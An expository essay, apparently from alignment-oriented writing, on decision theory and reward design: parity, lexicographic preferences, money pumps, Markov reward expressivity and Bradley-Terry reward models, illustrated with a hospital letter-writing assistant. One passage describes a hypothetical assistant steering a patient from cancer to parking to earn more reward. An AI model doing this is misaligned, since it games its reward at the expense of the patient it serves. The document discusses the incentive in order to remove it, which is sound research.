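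In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang herself argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls this parity, or being "on a par". Most philosophers assume instead that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. If Chang is right, the doctors are right that neither letter is better and that the two aren't equal, but wrong if they conclude that the letters can't be compared.

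To show that such letters are comparable, Chang uses a chain of small steps. Suppose a kind letter is so badly written that A is clearly better. We improve its kindness a little at a time until it becomes B. It seems odd that one tiny improvement in a single respect could turn a letter we can compare with A into one we can't. If no step does this, B is comparable with A too.

Chang acknowledges that this resembles the old puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. She argues that her cases are different because they don't depend on vague words. Elson disagrees in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) because he thinks "is comparable with" is vague, so the chain proves no more than the heap argument does. If he is right, the small-improvement argument is unaffected, but the chain gives no reason to prefer parity to incomparability.

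If the doctors are ignorant, there may be a correct number for each letter, and better information would bring the hospital's developers closer to it. If "better" is vague, several sets of numbers are equally acceptable. If the letters are incomparable or on a par, any single set of numbers misrepresents how they compare. The developers can find out how much this matters without settling the whole dispute, by improving A further until most doctors prefer it to B. If one more clear sentence is enough, a single score will seldom mislead them. If A can improve a great deal and most doctors still don't prefer it, the score will often rank one letter above the other when the doctors wouldn't.

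### When one value always comes first

A person can rank any two letters and still have a ranking that no utility function represents. Suppose the hospital always prefers the more candid letter and uses kindness only to break exact ties. Philosophers and economists call this a lexicographic ranking, because dictionaries order words the same way. The economist Gérard Debreu made it the standard example of a complete and transitive ranking without a utility function.

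For the proof, let candor c and kindness k each take any real value from 0 to 10, and suppose some function U(c, k) represents the ranking.

1. For each value of c, the kindest letter ranks above the least kind one, so U(c, 10) is greater than U(c, 0), and there is an interval between the two numbers.
2. The intervals for different values of c don't overlap, because the least kind letter at a higher c still ranks above the kindest letter at a lower c.
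3. Every interval contains a fraction, so each value of c has a fraction that belongs to it alone.
4. All fractions fit on one numbered list, but the real numbers from 0 to 10 do not. There aren't enough fractions, so U can't exist.

*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) gives another example, in which someone entering heaven chooses how good each of infinitely many days will be. One sequence of days is better than another if it is better on all but finitely many days. No sequence is best, so if real numbers could represent this ranking, some numbered list of sequences would contain, for every sequence, a better one. But we can always construct a sequence better than every sequence on the list, by making its nth day better than any of the first n days of the first n sequences. So real numbers can't represent this ranking either.

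Debreu's problem disappears if the options themselves fit on a numbered list x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. We can then give each option x the utility

U(x) = the sum of 1/2ⁿ for every n such that xₙ ranks below x

If x beats y, then y and everything below it are below x, so U(x) is larger than U(y). Letters are finite strings of characters, so they can be put on a numbered list. Every complete and transitive ranking of letters therefore has a utility function, even if candor always comes first. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the hospital can use 11 × candor + kindness, so that one point of candor outweighs all ten points of kindness. This gives A 103, the balanced draft 72 and B 53. With scores in hundredths of a point, the weight on candor would have to be more than 1,000.

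The formula works only if the hospital knows what scores each reply will get. Suppose one reply is certain to get 5 for candor and 10 for kindness, for a utility of 65. Another is certain to get 0 for kindness, but has a 5 percent chance of getting 6 for candor and a 95 percent chance of getting 5. Its expected candor is higher, at 5.05, but its expected utility is only 11 × 5.05 = 55.55. A hospital that puts expected candor first would have to choose the second reply, even though the first has the higher expected utility under the formula.

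Absolute priority conflicts with the continuity axiom. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. A hospital might similarly prefer a warm, accurate letter to a curt, accurate one, but refuse to risk deceiving a patient for the sake of warmth. If the warm letter has a utility of 10, the curt one 9 and a deceptive one 0, a gamble between the warm and deceptive letters beats the curt one whenever the chance of deception is below 10 percent. Any other finite utilities in the same order would also give a threshold above zero. If the hospital instead gives deception a utility of minus infinity, every letter with any chance of deceiving has the same expected utility, whether the risk is one in a million or one in two. Since a patient could misunderstand almost any letter, the assistant would then have no guidance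 on which to choose.

Gustafsson argues that people shouldn't have such priorities, because anyone who did would accept a fixed loss to remove a risk, no matter how small the risk was. The hospital, for instance, would delay every letter by a day to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of deceiving someone. He admits that the principle behind this argument may be less plausible than the ones he uses for the other axioms. But many people who say that honesty comes first would probably object to the delay. This suggests that they give honesty a very large weight, which a single number can represent, rather than absolute priority.

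### Several utility functions instead of one

Economists have also worked out what remains of utility theory without completeness. In 1962 Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, there is still a utility function that gives the higher number to the preferred option whenever there is a preference. But it may also give different numbers to A and B when there is no preference between them, so nobody can recover the gaps from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. For a ranking that is transitive and meets suitable versions of independence and continuity, they proved that there is a set such that

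X ≽ Y if and only if the average of u(X) is at least the average of u(Y) for every u in the set

If the functions disagree about which of two options is better, the ranking has a gap there.

Suppose the doctors think candor should make up between 30 and 70 percent of the score, and kindness the rest. Each weight w on candor gives a utility function wc + (1 − w)k. Letter D is a clumsier version of A, with 8 for candor and 3 for kindness.

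| Letter | Candor, kindness | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| A+ | 10, 4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| B | 4, 9 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| D | 8, 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

A+ beats A at every weight, and A beats D. But B beats both A and A+ at a weight of 0.3 and loses to both at 0.7. The set therefore reproduces the doctors' judgments, which the middle column alone can't do. The hospital still needs a separate rule to decide whether to send A+ or B.

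*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also suggests giving each option an interval of utilities. This uses less information, so it can miss that one option is better than another. With the table's numbers, A would get the interval from 5.5 to 7.5, and A+ would get 5.8 to 8.2. If one letter beats another only when its whole interval is higher, A+ no longer beats A, although everyone agrees that A+ is better. Chang argues more generally, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that no interval representation of value is compatible with parity.

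Sets of utility functions have a surprising consequence when chance decides which letter goes out. Suppose a coin toss determines the letter under either of two plans, where B+ is a slightly improved B:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B+ |
| Second | B | A |

However the coin lands, the doctors don't think the second plan's letter is worse than the first plan's. But both plans give equal chances of a candid letter and a kind one, and the first plan's version of each is better. Every utility function in the set therefore gives the first plan a higher average, so the hospital has to prefer it.

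That breaks what *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* calls the Never Worse Principle: you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. The paper argues that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences that keeps this principle must give up transitivity. Giving up the principle seems better to me than ranking options in a circle, especially for a hospital that writes thousands of letters and cares about their overall results.

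### Losing a good letter through a series of trades

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that people who break them can end up paying for something they could have had for free. Philosophers call a series of trades that leads to this a money pump. Gustafsson imagines a professor in 1955 with three job offers. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays a lot more. The dean charges her $20 for each switch to an offer she prefers. After three switches she has her first offer back and is $60 poorer.

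A professor who foresaw this would stop early, so Gustafsson changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to end the discussion and let her keep the full professorship for a small fee. If she refuses, he will offer the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, the assistant professorship. She knows that she would accept the last offer, and so she would accept the associate professorship before it. At the start, then, she is choosing between paying to keep the full professorship and ending up an associate professor. She pays, although she could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing every offer.

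The simplest money pump against incomplete preferences takes two trades. Suppose the hospital's current draft is A+, and an editing program proposes replacing it with B. The doctors have no preference between the two, so they may accept. The program then proposes replacing B with A, and they may accept again for the same reason. If they do, they end up with A, which they consider worse than A+.

But the doctors don't have to accept both proposals. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, suggests a rule that prevents the loss: never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, once the doctors have given up A+ for B, they can't accept A.

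Thornley also proves that the rule never makes anyone act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers and their own later choices. Suppose the rule made the doctors keep B when they preferred A. Since they prefer A+ to A, they would also prefer A+ to B. They would have foreseen that giving up A+ could lead only to something worse, so they wouldn't have given it up.

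Thornley disputes the common claim in AI safety that mathematical theorems show any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited. He examines the theorems people cite and finds that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't involve exploitation. A critic replied in the comments with a short proof that an agent that can't be pumped for money must avoid cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding cycles isn't enough to make an agent maximize expected utility. The proof also assumes completeness, because the critic's agent has a price for every switch between two situations.

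Gustafsson agrees that the two-trade argument is too weak, and offers a longer one. The program now proposes up to four drafts in turn, and the first one that the doctors accept is final. If they refuse all four, they keep A+. A− is slightly worse than A, B− is slightly worse than B, and the doctors can't rank any version of A against any version of B. They reason backward from the last offer:

| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing can lead to | What a cautious doctor would do |
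|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B− | A+ | Either |
| Third | B | B− or A+ | Accept, since refusing could give something worse than B and nothing better |
| Second | A− | B | Either |
| First | A | A− or B | Accept, since refusing could give something worse than A and nothing better |

Cautious doctors therefore accept A at once, although they could have kept A+ by refusing every offer. Unlike in the two-trade version, they must take the loss at the first offer.

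Thornley's rule defeats this version too. It forbids the doctors to accept A− after refusing A, or B− after refusing B. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to B or A+, and neither is worse than A.

Gustafsson's book, which predates Thornley's post, considers a similar strategy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He objects that a rational choice should depend only on what is still available. By the fourth offer, B is gone. The doctors don't prefer A+ to B−, so he sees nothing irrational in taking B−. If they rejected it because they once turned down something better, they would be letting a sunk cost influence them.

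That may be right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't show that doctors who follow the rule lose anything. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes, Gustafsson asks whether rational agents must obey the axioms, while Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will. Developers can program an assistant to keep a list of rejected drafts whether or not rationality requires it. The paper also takes the success of such rules as a reason to doubt Gustafsson's principle that only the remaining options matter.

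The list of rejected drafts creates its own problems. Suppose the doctors give up A+ for B, and B then unexpectedly becomes unavailable. If only A and A− are left, the rule forbids both. An assistant that sees B first may also refuse drafts that it would otherwise have accepted. Over a long series of choices, it may come to behave as if it had a complete ranking that depends on which drafts it saw first.

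Some researchers want AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers an assistant that gets a different reward function for each kind of task but still maximizes the total. Suppose replies about parking usually earn 9 points and replies about cancer usually earn 6. The assistant would then gain 3 points by changing the subject from a patient's cancer to parking. The paper proposes that the assistant rank replies within each kind of task but have no preference between one sequence of tasks and another, which would remove the incentive to change the subject. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems.

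## Check whether a reward can express goals that unfold over time

Patients often write to a hospital more than once, and the right reply may depend on the hospital's earlier replies. A patient who has just read a blunt letter may need a gentle one next. If the hospital's ranking of whole correspondences meets the four axioms of expected utility, a utility function can represent it by giving each correspondence a number. But an assistant in training gets its reward one letter at a time, and a Markov reward for the second letter can't depend on the first unless the state includes it. The hospital therefore has to check whether the rewards for single letters can be added up to reproduce the ranking it wants.

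### A fifth axiom about time

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a reward can express goals that unfold over time. They start from a ranking of finite histories and of gambles over histories. The ranking doesn't depend on the environment, which only determines which histories can happen. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onward, the gamble over histories that it produces always ranks at least as high. A policy can therefore rank lower at first and still count as better.

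Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is about putting the same step in front of two different histories. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the history A with t placed before it. Each step must have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for every A and B,

p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A, where p = 1/(1 + γ(t))

The simplest case is when γ(t) is 1, which makes p one half. Suppose t is a routine message confirming that the hospital has received a question, A is a candid reply and B is a gentle one. On the left, a coin toss gives either the message followed by the candid reply, or the gentle reply alone. On the right, it gives either the message followed by the gentle reply, or the candid reply alone. Both sides give an even chance of each reply and of the message. The hospital has to be indifferent between the two sides, so it can't care which reply the message comes before.

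Writing the axiom in terms of utilities and rearranging it gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

The extra step may shrink the difference between A and B, but it can't reverse it. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the usual rule for discounted rewards, which adds the reward now to the discounted value of whatever follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward and a discount of this form reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets all five axioms.

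In this theorem, the discount must be the γ(t) that makes the fifth axiom true of the hospital's own ranking, so it can't be chosen separately. It can vary from step to step. If it is 1 everywhere, the rewards simply add up. If it is 0 for the step that closes a patient's case, nothing after that step counts.

The hospital's preferences can easily violate the fifth axiom. Suppose it prefers to send a candid letter to a patient who has heard nothing, but a gentle letter to one who has just received a candid letter. If A is the candid letter, B is the gentle one, and t is a candid letter already sent, then the hospital prefers A to B but t·B to t·A. The discount γ(t) would have to be negative, so no Markov reward fits. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask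 whether that is appropriate.

### One of each, in either order

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* contains a small example of the same problem. In a simple version, an agent moves left or right, arrives at the same second state either way, and moves left or right again. The designer wants one move of each kind and doesn't mind which comes first. Let r₁ be the rewards for the first move and r₂ the rewards for the second, after any discounting. The four possible returns are

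V(left, right) = r₁(left) + r₂(right)

V(right, left) = r₁(right) + r₂(left)

V(left, left) = r₁(left) + r₂(left)

V(right, right) = r₁(right) + r₂(right)

Together, the mixed sequences "left, right" and "right, left" use the same four rewards as the repetitive sequences "left, left" and "right, right", so the two pairs have the same total return. If both mixed sequences earn the highest possible return M, each pair adds up to 2M. Neither repetitive sequence can earn more than M, so both must earn exactly M. Any reward that makes both mixed sequences optimal therefore makes both repetitive ones optimal too.

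A hospital that wants to send one candid letter and one gentle letter, in either order, has this problem if the state records only whether the assistant is writing the first or second letter. The hospital can solve it by also recording which kind of letter went out first. The reward can then be 1 for a second letter of the other kind, and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up in which Abel and his co-authors resolve the example by enlarging the state.

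A language model that reads the earlier letters in its prompt has the information it needs, but the reward must also depend on those letters. If reviewers score each letter without seeing the previous one, the sequence of two candid letters and the sequence of two gentle letters together earn as much as the two mixed sequences, as in the equations.

If an agent remembers every letter, each new letter multiplies the number of situations it has to learn about. A short summary, such as what kind of letter came last, is often enough, but someone has to work out which summary the goal depends on.

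### An algorithm that finds a reward or rules one out

Abel and colleagues let the designer describe a task in three ways: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies from better to worse, or ranking trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. For each kind of description, they prove that in some environments no Markov reward can express certain tasks.

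Some of these failures are harmless. In one example, an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in what they would do in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule this case out by assumption, since both policies produce the same histories.

Whether a Markov reward can work also depends on how strictly it has to follow the list of acceptable policies. Suppose the hospital accepts any pair of letters in which at least one is candid. No Markov reward can give the three acceptable sequences the same total and the unacceptable one a lower total, by the same argument as before. But a reward of 1 for each candid letter gives the acceptable sequences 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. This separates the acceptable sequences from the unacceptable one, although an assistant that maximizes the reward will always send two candid letters.

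For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The version for a list of acceptable policies works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it can be expected to visit each state, giving later visits less weight according to the discount.
2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
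3. Look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and put each of the altered policies at least ε below them, with ε as large as possible.
4. If the largest ε is above 0, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that there are none.

Step 3 is a linear program because a policy's return is its expected visits multiplied by the rewards and added up. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently. In the example with left and right, each repetitive sequence would need a return at least ε lower than each mixed one. But the two repetitive sequences have the same total return as the two mixed ones, so ε can't be above 0, and the algorithm finds that no suitable reward exists.

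The paper also tested how common such failures are. For each setting, it drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in an environment with four states and three actions, and ran the algorithm on each. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Failures were more frequent when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. This suggests that inexpressible tasks aren't rare, but the environments were tiny and the tasks random, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a hospital's goals would be impossible to express as a reward.

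A second experiment tested a reward designed by the algorithm. The agent moved around a small grid with a goal and a fire, and slipped sideways 35 percent of the time. Only two policies were acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, a standard learning program given the designed reward quickly found one of them. Given the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behavior. The comparison favored the designed reward because the acceptable policies had already been built into it.

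The algorithm needs a full model of the environment and a complete description of the task. A hospital has neither for its patients' letters, but it can still apply the method to a simplified example with two letters and two styles. That is enough to find the problem with reviewers who see one letter at a time.

### Candor and kindness over a hospital stay

Suppose each letter during a hospital stay earns points for candor and for kindness. The assistant can handle the stay in three ways, with total (candor, kindness) scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Many doctors would choose (4, 4), because the other two leave the patient with either no kindness or no candor.

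With a weighted sum, the assistant will prefer one of the extremes to the balanced stay, whatever weights the hospital picks. If candor has a weight of w and kindness a weight of 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the extremes score 10w and 10(1 − w). These scores add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. The balanced stay always scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4.

The minimum of the two totals does favor the balanced stay, by 4 to 0. But once chance is involved, the hospital has to decide whether to take the minimum before or after averaging. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin for each patient and gives her one of the two extreme stays:

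| Policy | Average candor, average kindness | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (10, 0) | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always (0, 10) | 0, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between the extremes | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) calls combining the averages "scalarized expected returns" and averaging the combined scores "expected scalarized returns". For the hospital, averaging the minimums seems clearly better, because it depends on what happens to each patient. The coin flip looks balanced only when the hospital averages over patients who each missed out on something.

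A single reward can express the average of the minimums if the state includes the running totals. The reward for each letter is the amount by which it raises the minimum of the two totals, without discounting. If a patient's totals so far are 4 for candor and 1 for kindness, a letter that adds 2 points of candor gets no reward, while one that adds 2 points of kindness raises the minimum from 1 to 3 and gets a reward of 2. Over the whole stay, these rewards add up to the final minimum.

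No amount of memory lets a reward express the minimum of the averages. Any reward, even one that depends on the full history, values a gamble at the average return of its possible results. If (10, 0) and (0, 10) both earn less than (4, 4), a coin flip between them must also earn less than (4, 4). But the minimum of the averages scores the coin flip 5 and (4, 4) only 4, so it ranks the coin flip higher.

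Ranking by the minimum of the averages conflicts with the independence axiom. Under this rule, (4, 4) ranks above (10, 0). Mixing each equally with (0, 10) gives averages of (2, 7) and (5, 5), whose minimums are 2 and 5, so the order reverses.

People sometimes prefer a coin flip to either of its results. If two patients equally need the only free bed, many doctors would rather toss a coin than choose who gets it. A reward can express this preference only if the history records the toss and a fair toss itself earns reward.

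### Several values, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result about when one Markov reward can rank every policy in the same order as a rule that combines the averages of several rewards. They consider the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to compare imperfect ones correctly. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank highest, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists.

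A single reward can reproduce a rule's whole ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum. This excludes taking the minimum, using kindness only to break ties in candor, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximizing kindness subject to a minimum for candor. There are a few trivial exceptions, such as when every policy earns less kindness than candor, so that the minimum is just the kindness reward. Skalse and Abate explain the result partly by noting that the best next action may depend on what the agent has already collected. But adding memory doesn't remove this limit, because the theorem applies to any set of states, including one that records the running totals.

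The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of a group's members. He assumed that each member and the group as a whole maximize expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a minimum requirement can break the independence axiom. Suppose the hospital wants as much kindness as possible, provided that average candor is at least 5. It prefers a policy with 5 for candor and 5 for kindness to one with 4 and 9, because the second isn't candid enough. Suppose it then mixes each policy equally with a third that gets 10 for candor and 0 for kindness. The first mixture averages 7.5 for candor and 2.5 for kindness, and the second averages 7 and 4.5. Both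 are candid enough, so the hospital prefers the second mixture for its greater kindness, reversing its original choice.

Risk aversion causes a different difficulty. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky policy has the higher average, at 5.5, but many people would choose the safe one. Economists usually represent such caution by applying a function to the total reward that flattens out as the total rises. With square roots, the safe policy averages 2.24 and the risky one 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no new Markov reward can build in this flattening when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If the new reward orders all trajectories the way the old one did, its return can only be a rescaled version of the old return, shifted by a constant, so it can't flatten out.

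The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, even those that can't occur. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other transformations are possible in some environments, such as those where paths never rejoin after they split. They think this is of little use, since the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one. That seems too pessimistic if the state can include a running total. If rewards aren't discounted during a stay, the reward for each letter could be the increase in the square root of the total, and the designer wouldn't need to know how patients respond.

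A penalty on variance is harder to express than a square root. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is heavy enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They suggest adding information to the state, and a reward given only for a total of 1 would then produce the right behavior. But it wouldn't reproduce the rest of the ranking. If the score is the average minus the variance, a guaranteed 10 scores 10, a guaranteed 0 scores 0, and an even chance of either scores 5 − 25 = −20. Independence requires the even chance to rank above the guaranteed 0, because 10 ranks above 0.

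Skalse and Abate also examine modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. In their example, an agent must always be able to return to its starting point, but it may obey without ever going back. A hospital might similarly want its assistant never to leave a patient without a way to reach a doctor, even if most patients don't need one.

Some tasks depend on what is possible in the environment. For any particular environment, an ordinary reward can express such a task, but no single reward can express it in every environment unless that dependence makes no real difference. Suppose the assistant refers patients to an online form. At one hospital, a nurse reads the form within an hour, and at another, nobody reads it. The referral should earn a penalty only at the second hospital. Developers could add "the patient can reach a doctor" to the state, but someone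 would then have to check whether it is true at each hospital.

In a related result, Abel and colleagues show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. Their algorithm can check a finite list of environments for a shared reward, so a company that sells the same assistant to ten hospitals could, in principle, test whether one reward suits all ten.

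### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic about what a single number can express. They say, in a passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote, that it can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as well as different ways of balancing the present against the future and different attitudes to risk. They treat methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, and expect a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward to cover them too.

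Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations miss some of the best compromises. The Pareto front is the set of options that can't be improved on one value without losing some of another. If the front bends inward, as it does at (4, 4), no weights will rank the options in the bend highest. This criticism is right about fixed weights. But Silver and colleagues claim that a scalar reward *can* represent weighted combinations, which doesn't limit it to them. The reward that tracks the lower running total is also a single number, and it ranks (4, 4) highest.

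That reward supports both sides. A scalar can express a compromise that no weighted sum reaches, but the hospital has to keep separate totals for candor and kindness to calculate it. Similarly, the claim about risk is true of the square-root example if the reward can depend on the running total, but false for a Markov reward that can't. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the reward can depend on.

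Vamplew and colleagues also argue that Silver and colleagues wrongly treat a single reward as the general case and several rewards as the special case. A single reward is a list of rewards with one item, so a method for several rewards also works for one, but not the reverse. This is correct, but it doesn't show that a given goal needs several rewards. An agent with separate scores for candor and kindness still needs a rule for choosing between policies. A single reward with enough memory can replace that rule if the rule meets the axioms of expected utility, but not if it ranks policies by the lower of their two average scores.

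They also argue that separate scores make it easier to adapt when goals change. If the hospital decides to double the weight on candor, an assistant that has learned about candor and kindness separately can adjust much faster than one that has learned only from their sum, which has to learn again. This is a good reason to keep the scores apart even when a single reward would express the hospital's present goal perfectly.

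Vamplew and colleagues also point out that pain requires an immediate response, whereas hunger can be left for hours or days, and conclude that a single reward signal couldn't combine the two. Pitis (2023) proves a more precise claim in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. If each objective has its own Markov reward but discount factors can differ between objectives, no Markov reward combines the objectives in a way that meets a set of plausible axioms.

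Suppose, for example, that the hospital discounts candor by a factor of 0.9 per letter and kindness by 0.5, and that each time it can send either a candid letter, which adds 1 point of candor, or a kind one, which adds 1.5 points of kindness. For today's letter, the kind one is worth more, 1.5 to 1. For the next letter, as judged today, the candid one is worth more, 0.9 to 0.75, so the hospital plans to send a kind letter and then a candid one. A Markov reward would favor the same letter both times. If the hospital starts its calculation afresh when the next letter is due, the kind letter is again worth more, and the hospital abandons its plan. To stick to the plan, the assistant has to remember how far into the correspondence it is. Pitis proposes a scheme that needs only one extra parameter for each objective, so a single reward can still express these goals, though not a Markov one.

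Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward may be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, learn and imitate others. They don't think it is enough for abilities such as social intelligence and the full use of human language, which they think involve several goals at once. The theorems are about which rankings a reward can express, so they don't settle whether a scalar reward is enough for these abilities. An agent might become socially skilled while pursuing a reward that doesn't express anyone's goals very well.

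### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops one of the axioms, continuity, and examines what kind of reward is left. It considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any gamble without it. If the ranking is otherwise well behaved, the agent needs a reward made of two numbers. The agent compares policies by the first number, which reflects the chance of avoiding the terrible outcome, and uses the second only to break ties. The familiar equation for rewards over time still holds, with the pair of numbers in place of one.

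If the hospital regards deceiving a patient as such an outcome, using two numbers works better than giving deception a utility of minus infinity, which makes every risk of it equally bad. With two numbers, the hospital chooses the letter with the smaller risk of deception and considers kindness only when the risks are the same. It would still have to accept long delays to remove tiny risks. Shakerinava and colleagues add that the best policies in this setting keep many convenient properties of the best policies for ordinary rewards, whereas those for goals with a fixed minimum requirement do not.

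GX-Chen and colleagues start from a different limitation. With a single known reward, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomize, so training has no reason to preserve variety. They propose using many possible rewards, each with a probability, and scoring a set of responses by the best one in it. Suppose half of the patients who send a certain question want a candid letter and half want a gentle one, and nothing in the question shows which. A suitable letter earns 1 and an unsuitable one 0. If the assistant writes one draft, it earns 0.5 on average whatever it does. If it writes two drafts independently, each candid with probability q, and only the better one counts, the average is

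½[1 − (1 − q)²] + ½[1 − q²]

This is 0.5 if the assistant always writes the same kind of letter, and peaks at 0.75 when q is one half. More generally, the paper proves that for any number of equally likely rewards with one suitable response each, the unique best policy gives every suitable response the same probability. The method fits a hospital where a doctor chooses between two drafts. It fits less well if the assistant sends its only draft straight to the patient, because the patient gains nothing from a draft the assistant could have written but didn't.

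In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to expressions in a language. A reward of 7, like a word outside a language, has no meaning by itself. It gets its meaning from the preferences it helps express, and two different reward functions can express the same preferences. On this view, a Markov reward is one of many languages for goals, and a designer can ask what each language can express and how easy it is to compute with.

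Abel and Ho's comparison lists several languages that can express more than a Markov reward, including ones that allow constraints, strict priorities, sensitivity to risk, or conditions on the order of events. They also cite a 2025 paper by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a total within a range. For example, a hospital might want a patient to get enough letters to feel informed, but not so many that she stops reading them. The 2025 method adds a running total to what the agent tracks, much like the reward for the lower of two totals.

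Markov rewards remain popular largely because they are easy to work with. An agent can calculate the value of a state from the next reward and the values of the states that follow, without revisiting the whole history. Some other languages keep this advantage. For goals that any good enough result satisfies, like the hospital's 80 percent rule, Abel and Ho list the computational advantages as unknown.

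*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 languages for specifying objectives and orders them by what they can express. It also warns that many methods for learning a reward from people assume that the goal is Markov. A hospital that needs a richer language may therefore have to develop its own method for learning what its doctors and patients want.

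## Check what a reward learned from human comparisons records

Even when some reward could express what a hospital wants, developers still have to find it. They usually train a reward model on reviewers' choices between pairs of replies. What the model's score can stand for depends on how much those choices reveal about the reviewers' values.

### From choices to a score

The usual method relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a reward r, and the probability that a judge picks reply A over reply B is

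P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

This is the logistic function of the difference d. If the rewards are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either reply. A lead of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent, and a lead of 5 makes it almost certain to win. Only differences matter, so the rewards have no natural zero, and adding 100 to all of them would leave these probabilities unchanged.

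*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers fit a reward model to such comparisons. For each pair, the network scores both replies, and the formula turns the difference into a probability for the reply the judge chose. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the chosen reply scores 0.5 higher than the other, its probability is 62 percent and the loss is 0.47. If it scores 0.5 lower, the loss is 0.97. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss.

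The fit assumes that all judges have the same underlying rewards and disagree only because of random errors, which are more common when two replies are close in reward. If 60 percent of judges pick A, the model treats A as slightly better for everyone. But two groups who want different things and never make an error could produce the same 60 percent. The formula also implies that odds multiply, so if A beats B by 3 to 2 and B beats C by 4 to 1, A should beat C by 6 to 1. Developers can check this in their data, and a large discrepancy suggests that the judges don't share one set of rewards.

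### A mild majority and an intense minority

Suppose reply A leaves a patient's odds for her next appointment, and reply B states them in the letter. Sixty percent of raters find A a little kinder and prefer it by 1 unit of utility. The other 40 percent would have decisions to make before the appointment, and they prefer B by 10. Give the reply that each rater likes less a utility of 0. If nobody makes an error, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability is also 0.6, which gives A a lead of

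r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The average utilities point the other way:

A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

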